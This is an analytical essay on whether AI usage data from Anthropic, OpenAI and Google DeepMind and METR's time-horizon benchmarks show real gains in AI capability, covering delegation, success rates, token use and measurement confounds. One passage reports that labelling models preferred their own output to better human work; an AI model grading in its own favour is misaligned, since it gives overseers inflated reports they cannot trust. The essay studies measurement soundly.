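Things other than AI capability still change. Engineers learn to brief agents, companies improve their internal tools, and managers may start to reward heavy use. The workforce changes too. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news article about a staff study that Anthropic published in October 2026, the company tripled in size in a year. At most a third of the employees at the end of that year had been there at the start, so only figures that follow each person separately avoid effects from the changing mix of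 employees.

### Harder tasks, but little full delegation

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. It also compared a total of 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year, using the same kind of automatic labelling as in its studies of customers.

| Internal Claude Code use | February 2025 | August 2025 |
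|---|---|---|
| Average task complexity (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Longest run of tool calls without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human messages per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Transcripts that involve building new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Transcripts that involve design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

The complexity scale runs from 1, a basic edit, to 5, expert work that would take a person weeks or months. A typical task around 3.2 is finding out why a Python program can't load one of its modules. A typical task around 3.8 is building a caching system, which stores results so that a program can reuse them.

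Part of this rise comes from a change in the kind of work. The categories can overlap, but features and planning together grew by less than a third of all transcripts. If those tasks score one point higher than the rest, the shift explains at most about half of the 0.6-point increase. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have become better at these tasks, but also that teams may have started using it for different work.

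The comparison is less informative than it looks because it starts in February 2025, when Anthropic had only just released Claude Code. The first sample mostly shows people getting used to a new product, while the second shows more practised users with a more mature one. Many of the engineers interviewed said they started with simple tasks and gradually delegated harder ones, which people may do even if the model never improves.

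Despite the growth in complexity, more than half of those surveyed said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. The two findings are compatible because an engineer can let the agent take 21 actions in a row and then read every line it wrote. Respondents may also have understood "fully delegate" differently, some counting only work that needs no checking and others including work that needs light review. Anthropic asked the question once, so the answers can't show whether full delegation was growing.

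The employees said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. But they were recalling the earlier figure, and their answers to their employer weren't anonymous.

Anthropic's later study of agent autonomy contains stronger evidence, because it measures how often tasks succeeded as well as how engineers used the tool. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Engineers growing tired of supervising could explain the fall in interventions, but not the higher success rate. Better instructions, better tools, or the new models Anthropic released in those months, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, could have improved both figures. The size of the improvement in success rate is unclear, because a doubling could mean a rise from 10% to 20%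 or from 40% to 80%.

### What following one person controls for

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) tracked individual employees over time and found that their output rose after they adopted new AI tools.

In a hypothetical example, an engineer who adopts an agent goes from 10 code changes a month to 16, while a colleague who doesn't adopt it goes from 20 to 22. The later month alone would suggest that the agent makes people less productive. Comparing each engineer with their own past removes the colleague's head start and any other lasting difference in talent or working style. Subtracting the colleague's increase of 2 from the adopter's increase of 6 then removes anything that affected both, such as a company-wide deadline, and leaves an estimated effect of 4 changes a month.

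The study compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of it. The adopters added much more code afterwards. The company deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code, which makes it less likely that the extra code was mostly rubbish.

However, the engineers chose when to adopt agents, and Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that the timing wasn't random. Someone about to start a large programming project has a good reason to try an agent that week, and would have written more code even without it. A person's job can also change over time. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that employees with at least a year at Anthropic were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025.

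Randomly assigning who could use AI would solve the timing problem, but such experiments are becoming hard to run. METR began one with software developers in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers were the ones who gained most from AI, the experiment would underestimate its benefit. METR also couldn't reliably measure time for developers who ran several agents at once.

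The comparison within employees estimates how much the tools add to a person's output, not how much the models have improved. If a new model helps adopters and non-adopters equally, its effect cancels out along with the effect of the deadline. Researchers could estimate the improvement by comparing the gains of people who adopted agents at different dates, when different models were available.

The study also found, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, that Anthropic's employees begin to tackle harder problems as soon as a new model is available. This is close to a comparison of work just before and after a model's release, which would best isolate the model's effect. However, people who build a model may be unusually keen to try it on difficult problems, and attempting a harder problem isn't the same as solving it.

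### Six agent hours for every human hour

By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were running six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1. Neither figure includes agents that run without a person directing them.

These ratios are hard to convert into an amount of work because agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. If the six hours include waiting, the agents worked for 1.2 hours per employee hour. If they cover only active work, employees' sessions were open for a combined 30 hours for every hour the employees worked. Some of the agents' work was looking after other agents, and the share of interactive sessions devoted to this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%.

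Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. Even for employees in non-technical jobs, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Hochstein (2026), who writes about software and complex systems, points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

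The bottleneck can also hide an improvement in the model. Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes and then waits 40 minutes for its user. A new model that does the same work in 5 minutes cuts the whole cycle from 50 minutes to 45, so the user and agent finish only 11% more tasks. Because each task takes half as much agent time, total agent hours fall if the user keeps the same number of agents.

Ordinary companies show a similar pattern. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both technologies made coding more productive, but only part of that gain carried through to the firms' software output. With agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A firm's output can therefore rise slowly even when the models are improving quickly. The extra revisions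 also suggest that Anthropic's finding about deleted and reversed code may not hold elsewhere.

### Research tasks of a fixed length at OpenAI

Success rates on tasks of a fixed length avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers tasks its researchers give to agents that would take a person an estimated two to four hours. Agents completed 23% of these tasks unaided in March 2026 and 46% in October.

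Comparing tasks within a fixed range of lengths prevents a shift to longer jobs from hiding improvement in the models. It also separates better results from greater trust, because trusting an agent more doesn't by itself help it finish a three-hour task.

As a rough estimate, the time horizon on these tasks grew from about 1.4 hours to 2.7 hours in seven months. This assumes that agents are equally likely to fail in each minute of a task's human-equivalent time, and that a typical task in the band takes three hours.

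Task length, among other things, can still change within the band. People have been delegating larger tasks over time, so typical tasks seem more likely to have become longer than shorter, in which case the published rise in success understates the improvement. If typical tasks had instead shortened from three and a half hours to two and a half, the same assumption implies that success would have risen from 23% to 35% with no change in the agents, which is about half the published increase.

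Success also depends on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If monitoring's share of tasks rose by 15 percentage points and serving code's share fell by the same amount, overall success would rise by about 8 points even if neither success rate changed. Such a shift is plausible, because OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, which covers January to August, lists monitoring among the uses of agents that had grown notably. Success rates for each kind of task within the band, in both March and October, would show how much of the increase came from a change in the mix of tasks.

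The share of tasks completed unaided also depends on how readily researchers intervene. A nervous researcher may correct an agent that would have recovered by itself, and the session then no longer counts as unaided. If agents could have finished 46% of the tasks alone in both months, but researchers intervened in half of those sessions in March and none in October, the published figure would double without any improvement in the model.

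OpenAI's earlier data suggest that less interference isn't the full explanation. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several task lengths. These rates include tasks in which a person had helped, so less interference can't easily explain the rise. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band still involved at least one intervention.

A model judged whether each of those tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents got better at leaving clear evidence, such as a finished test report, the analysis could include a different mix of tasks. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they probably got better at explaining them. Even so, a doubling within a fixed band is much better evidence of capability than a rise in running time or in the size of requests.

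### Why token growth is a poor measure of work

OpenAI's researchers have also rapidly increased their use of tokens, which the company reports as what the tokens would cost at API prices. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes the company's chart as showing daily use per researcher rising from about $50 in April to $150 in June and $600 in late August. By October, the median was $2,400, 48 times the April figure. Over roughly the same period, unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks only doubled.

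Tokens measure what agents consume. An agent that fails ten times before it succeeds uses more tokens than one that succeeds on its first try, and five agents that try the same idea use about five times as many as a single agent.

Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July began when employees gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the same workers responded within weeks to a stronger model, as we would expect if capability drives delegation. But they would also have spent more if the new model cost more per token or produced longer reasoning.

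Incentives can also inflate token use. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an AI assistant. Many stopped just above the target, and 31% of queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work. When the company lowered the target to 100, queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. An employee quoted in Anthropic's study described "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything, so the AI companies' own figures may include some inflated use too.

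Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because attendance fell. OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people. Wasted tokens can't explain these declines, but better documentation or more reliable systems could.

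### Google DeepMind's more cautious figures

Google DeepMind's report on its own work in October 2026 gives a different impression. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab found no significant speed-up in its AI progress.

DeepMind's 88% is compatible with OpenAI's 46% because OpenAI's figure covers tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over, while DeepMind's covers code changes in general. If engineers handed over a quarter of their changes completely and agents finished 46% of those unaided, agents would complete 11.5% of all changes alone and the other 88.5% would need a person. The DeepMind figure also shows that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of autonomy, since a model can write nearly every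 line while an engineer decides what each one should do.

A few weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. AI that helps with 88% of changes under human direction could fit that description too. The two statements are still hard to reconcile on whether progress has sped up, and the October report has the advantage of being based on measurements.

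### Unusual workplaces with something to sell

All three companies benefit when people believe their models can do valuable work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian story in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind Anthropic's employment study, published shortly before an expected stock market listing. The companies choose which measures to publish, and outsiders can't check the underlying records. Some of the published results are unflattering, including agents that mostly wait and a 75% failure rate on serving code. These deserve somewhat more trust than the impressive ones, because a company that only wanted to advertise would have left them out.

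*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that open-ended research remained challenging for frontier agents. The evaluators, who work outside the AI companies and are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, call the finding tentative and disclose their own potential biases. The finding is compatible with OpenAI's figures, because a task that a researcher can define and hand over in one message is rarely open-ended.

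AI companies are also far from typical workplaces. Their employees often get models before the public does, and when an agent keeps failing, they can ask the people who built it for help, so their figures are a poor guide to average use elsewhere. This matters less for judging what models can do, because a task that an agent really completes at OpenAI is one the model can do under good conditions. But those conditions complicate measuring progress, because the companies keep improving them along with the models.

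Other companies have more to change before they can delegate in the same way. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI.

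## Success rates, and how usage compares with benchmarks

A request shows only what someone hopes an AI can do. The success rate on tasks of a given size is closer to a measure of capability, because it doesn't rise just because users expect more. METR also calculates its time horizons from success rates, so researchers can put everyday use and benchmarks on the same scale.

### A time horizon from everyday use

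In its January 2026 report, Anthropic used conversations and API records from November 2025 to estimate a measure comparable to METR's time horizon. Claude read each conversation or record, estimated how long a professional would need for the task without AI, and judged whether the AI had succeeded. Anthropic averaged the time estimates and success judgments for every type of task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and fitted a straight line to average success against average human time. The measure is the task length at which the line reaches 50% success.

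| Source | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| Claude API | 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai | About 19 hours |
| METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 hours |
| METR, Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |

Sonnet 4.5 is the fair comparison, since Opus 4.5 came out just after Anthropic took the sample. The 19-hour figure for Claude.ai is an extrapolation, because success in chat fell so slowly that Anthropic had to extend the line to reach 50%.

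The API figure looks close to METR's, perhaps partly by luck. Success in the API fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, or about 3 percentage points per hour. If Claude's judgements overstated success by 5 points, the true rate would fall to 50% at about 2 hours; if they understated it by 5 points, at about 5 hours. Anthropic checked the labels only for "directional accuracy", so an error of that size is quite possible. The definition of success matters even more, since even expert users stayed well below 50% under the stricter test of verified success that Anthropic later used for Claude Code.

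API users' success rate also fell surprisingly little as tasks got longer. If a model with a two-hour horizon is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task's human-equivalent time, it should complete 84% of half-hour tasks and 18% of five-hour tasks. API users had a lower success rate than that on short tasks and a much higher one on long tasks.

Results on short tasks may be poor because each API record captures a single call. If a test fails in one call and the agent fixes the code in the next, the first call may be counted as a failure.

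Averaging by type of task could also distort the slope, because the points on the line represent different kinds of work instead of short and long versions of the same work. On Claude.ai, for example, requests for help with everyday life would take a person 1.8 hours on average, and Claude judged 78% of them successful. Software requests would take 3.3 hours, with a success rate of 61%. Software may have a lower success rate because mistakes in code are easier to spot, not because the tasks are longer.

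### How users make long tasks succeed

METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas users choose which tasks to give a model. Suppose a model could complete 30 of 100 possible five-hour tasks. Users have a fair idea of which ones it can complete, so they give it 24 of those 30 and only 14 of the other 70. The recorded success rate is then 63%, more than double the 30% it would achieve on the full set.

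Users also split large tasks and correct errors along the way. The model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at a five-hour task 18% of the time if it attempts the task in one go. Splitting the task into five one-hour steps doesn't help by itself, because each step has a 71% chance of success and all five must succeed. But if the user notices each failed step and has the model retry it once, the chance of success rises to 91% per step and 64% for the whole task. This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first.

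Chat users' ability to ask for corrections probably explains much of the difference between chat and the API. A chat user can say that a formula is wrong and get a new one, while an API record contains only one response. Anthropic calls its result an "effective task horizon" because it reflects both the model and its users. The 19-hour figure is therefore useful for judging what people can achieve with Claude, but it greatly overstates what Claude can do alone.

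Selection can also hide progress. Anthropic points out that users may respond to a better model by bringing harder versions of the same type of task, so the curve might not improve. A clear rise would still be fairly good evidence of progress if Anthropic kept the same labelling model and users didn't start correcting Claude more often.

### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the longest Claude Code turns, which lasted about 42 to 45 minutes, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5. This gap does not necessarily mean that even the users who give Claude the most autonomy let it do only a seventh of what it can handle.

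But the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran, while the five hours is how long a person would need for the task. If an agent takes 25 minutes to do a five-hour job, a 42-minute turn at the same speed covers more than eight hours of human work. If the agent is no faster than a person, the turn covers only 42 minutes of human work. The longest turns would match METR's horizon if Claude worked about seven times as fast as a person.

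Nobody has published the ratio of human working time to AI working time for the longest turns. In its January report, Anthropic estimated that people using Claude.ai finish tasks 9 to 12 times as fast as they would alone, depending on how much education the prompt requires. At a ratio of nine, a 42-minute turn would cover 6.3 hours of human work, and the apparent gap between usage and benchmarks would vanish. However, long coding turns include a lot of waiting, which could make the real ratio much lower.

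Anthropic acknowledges the problem in a footnote, saying it doesn't try to reason across the two measures. But in the main text it still concludes that the two together suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. Baumann and colleagues make a similar comparison when they describe their longest turns, at 55 minutes, as well below METR's 12-hour estimate.

The two figures also involve different standards of reliability. METR's horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, which is too often for most jobs. If failure is equally likely in each minute, a model with a five-hour horizon reaches 80% success on tasks of about 1.6 hours and 95% on tasks of about 22 minutes. Someone who needs the work to be right 19 times out of 20 would be sensible to delegate only tasks of about 22 minutes or less, and wouldn't be underusing the model by doing so.

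The way people supervise agents provides better evidence for an overhang. Claude Code users approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, so most of those pauses don't change what the agent does. But users of coding agents push back on nearly half of the results, which suggests that they couldn't hand over much larger jobs without losing quality. Anthropic found that its employees intervened less while success on their hardest tasks doubled, which could reflect unused ability or the stronger models that arrived in the same months. An experiment could test for an overhang more directly by encouraging a random group of users to delegate larger tasks, then comparing success rates by task size.

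### METR's horizons in late 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder, mostly software tasks with checkable answers. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

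The exact lengths are uncertain because it is expensive to time people on very long tasks. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version of the test, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

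The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the people METR timed differ a lot in speed, and a systematic error as large as those differences would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This wouldn't affect the growth rate, because every horizon would shift by the same factor. The growth rate would be biased if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test for.

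Doublings of the time horizon do not all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

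If the typical request in usage data grows from 5 minutes of human work to 20, the AI may therefore need hardly any extra ability to complete it. The growth in Codex requests above eight hours of human work is more informative, because in that range longer tasks are harder for AI.

METR's numbers grow fastest on the work that suits models best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress may be slower on work that is harder to check.

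METR's November update included some tasks that are hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models had improved on hard-to-score tasks, though, so these weak results don't show that progress has stopped.

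### The same direction at different speeds

If usage and METR's horizons both tracked the same underlying ability, we might expect them to grow at similar rates. The table converts several of the trends into doubling times:

| Measure | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | – | 3.6 months |
| Median Codex user's largest request in a month | About 38 minutes to 2.5 hours, December 2025 to May 2026 | About 2.5 months |
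| Longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns | 25 to 45 minutes, October 2025 to early January 2026 | About 3.5 months, followed by a decline |
| Time horizon implied by OpenAI's internal success rates | 1.4 to 2.7 hours, March to October 2026 | About 7.5 months |
| Value of the average Claude Code session | Up 27%, October 2025 to April 2026 | About 17 months |

The Codex figures are estimates from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted separately for each month to the shares of users with requests above one hour and above eight hours. The May curve predicts that 82% of users would send a request above 30 minutes. Johnston and colleagues measured 80.6%, so the curve seems to describe the data fairly well.

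Several of these measures rose, but at different speeds. The median Codex user's largest request grew faster than METR's horizon, partly because people were sending more requests. The average Claude Code session grew far more slowly. The longest turns briefly kept pace with METR's horizon, but they measure running time, which can grow for other reasons. However, the share of directive chats fell in late 2025, and Baumann and colleagues found no clear rise in the longest turns during 2026.

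OpenAI's internal success rates are the closest match to what METR measures, because they count completed work of a given size. The horizon they imply doubled about half as fast as METR's and was about a tenth as long as METR's highest figure. Some of this difference may arise because OpenAI's researchers and METR estimate human time differently. The difference is also consistent with slower progress on messy work that has no automatic check.

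Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is much larger. He compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons, which he extrapolated from the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. Naam concludes that benchmark trends badly overstate both what AI can do in real work and how fast it is improving.

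The comparison at 80% depends heavily, though, on how many tasks are impossible. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are, perhaps because the agent lacks access to a file. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible regardless of length. To reach 80% overall, the model must complete 94% of the rest. If failure is equally likely in each minute, this cuts the 80% horizon to little more than a quarter of what it would be if every task were possible, while the 50% horizon falls by only 23%. If 20% of tasks are impossible, no task is short enough for the model to reach 80%, however capable it is. The gap at 50% is therefore more informative, and it is still large, at about tenfold.

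### What real sessions contain that tests leave out

Coding benchmarks usually give an agent one complete description of a problem and run tests on the result. Ordinary use looks different in Baumann and colleagues' data from open-source projects. The most common specific kind of prompt, at 18%, asked the agent to explain existing code or behaviour, while only 12% of prompts asked for new code. In a quarter of sessions, people wrote all the committed code themselves and used the agent for other help.

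The study calls the most common type of user an "expert nitpicker", someone who has a stable goal but corrects the details. An agent working for such a user has to satisfy preferences that the first message may not mention, so the user could send back code that passes its tests.

*RealSWE* (2026) rewrites benchmark problems in the casual, direct style of actual requests to make them more realistic. It bases that style on 718 opening prompts from the same open-source sessions. Because it uses only the first request of each session, it can't show how well agents respond to corrections.

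Measures of success in real sessions give quite different impressions. In Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat dataset, a labelling model gave 87.5% of sessions a success rating of at least 50 out of 100. Yet users interrupted the agent or pushed back on half of all prompts, and only 59% of the code that agents wrote survived into commits. Both can be true because a session can end well after several corrections. A benchmark that scores only the first attempt would count many of those sessions as failures.

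Ratings also leave out sessions that developers abandon before anything reaches the public record. The average rating was 73.2, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that the true average would be 58.6 if 20% of all sessions were missing and deserved a zero.

Users' acceptance of code doesn't prove that it is good either. When agents wrote nearly all the committed code, users kept 65% of what the agents produced, compared with 56% when people and agents shared the writing. But those commits introduced 0.47 potential security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work and 0.12 for code written by people alone. Users may have kept more of the code because they checked it less. The comparison is imperfect because people may hand over different kinds of software entirely to agents.

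Epoch AI avoided this problem in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) by grading models by hand on tasks from its own research. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ considerably in how well they do useful work. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

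Delegating to a model that never meets the full standard can still make sense. If an employee can turn a draft that is 82% of the way to that standard into a finished report in an hour, the draft may save most of a day. Increased use of such a model is evidence that it is helpful, but not that it can complete the whole task.

### Whether AI makes developers faster

METR has also tested AI on real work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided when they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

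This weakens the assumption, behind much of the usage evidence, that people stop delegating when the results are poor. These developers were experts who had just done the work, yet they didn't notice that AI was slowing them down. A rise in delegation can therefore reflect a false belief about what AI achieves, which can persist even after people have used it.

The result also shows that benchmark scores are poor predictors of how AI affects someone's work. In METR's tests, the best models of the time completed hour-long software tasks in about half of attempts. But experts working on their own projects are faster than newcomers, have high standards and must spend time checking the AI's work.

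Unlike the first experiment, METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025, estimated that AI saved developers time. The estimated reduction was 18% for developers who had taken part in the first experiment, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, it was 4%, and that interval also included zero. AI had probably become more useful to the returning developers, but the experiment couldn't show this reliably.

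One reason is reluctance to work without AI, which kept some developers out of the study. Even among participants, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. Suppose AI halves the time for 30 of 100 equally long tasks and doesn't affect the others, saving 15% overall. If developers hold back 20 of those 30 tasks, the measured saving will be only about 6%.

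The reluctance is good evidence that AI has become part of how developers work, but weaker evidence of what it can do. Turning down paid work means giving up income, so it is more convincing than praise in a survey. However, the first experiment showed that developers can be wrong about how much time AI saves, and they may prefer working with AI because it takes less effort, even when it isn't faster.

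### Whether usage and benchmarks share errors

Usage data provide evidence independent of benchmarks if the two have different causes of error. Suppose each has a 20% chance of wrongly showing progress. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. If half of each measure's errors come from a shared cause, the chance is 11%. Agreement between them is then still evidence of progress, but much weaker evidence than if their errors were independent.

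The labelling models are one possible shared cause, but the errors in the two approaches are largely separate. METR mostly relies on automatic scoring and measured human times for shorter tasks, while Anthropic's usage horizon depends on Claude to judge both task length and success. Labelling errors are a more serious problem within the usage data, because a long, polished report may lead a labelling model to overestimate both the quality of the work and the size of the task. Long tasks would then appear more successful than they are, which could be another reason Anthropic's curve is so flat.

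Epoch's trial gives some grounds for this worry, because models preferred their own output to better human work. But Baumann and colleagues compared several labelling models with human judgements before choosing one. Human reviewers rated the 100 sessions they checked 78.3 on average, slightly above the labelling model's average for the whole dataset, so that model doesn't seem to have been too generous.

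Another weakness of usage data is that companies can control what gets published. Outside researchers can run a benchmark on any public model, but those given access to a company's usage records can't always publish what they find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted, but readers can't check most of the reasoning.

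Public session logs avoid this dependence on AI companies. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, but 5,785 of those come from SWE-chat, so the two studies aren't independent. Both cover developers who published their logs, who may work differently from employees on private projects.

Benchmark news links the two kinds of evidence more directly. If developers read that AI can now do 27-hour tasks and respond by asking agents to rebuild entire applications, requests will get larger because of the benchmark. An inflated score would then inflate the usage data too. This problem affects the success rate at a fixed task size much less than the number of large requests, because reading about a benchmark doesn't make the agent more likely to succeed.

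How companies train models also affects both benchmark scores and usage data. Training on problems with checkable answers improves scores on tests made of such problems, and it also helps people who use agents to write software. Both measures are then right about coding, but treating either as evidence of general ability leads to the same mistake. Most of the detailed usage data comes from coding agents, so its agreement with METR's horizons is weak evidence about whether models have improved at choosing a research question or judging an argument.
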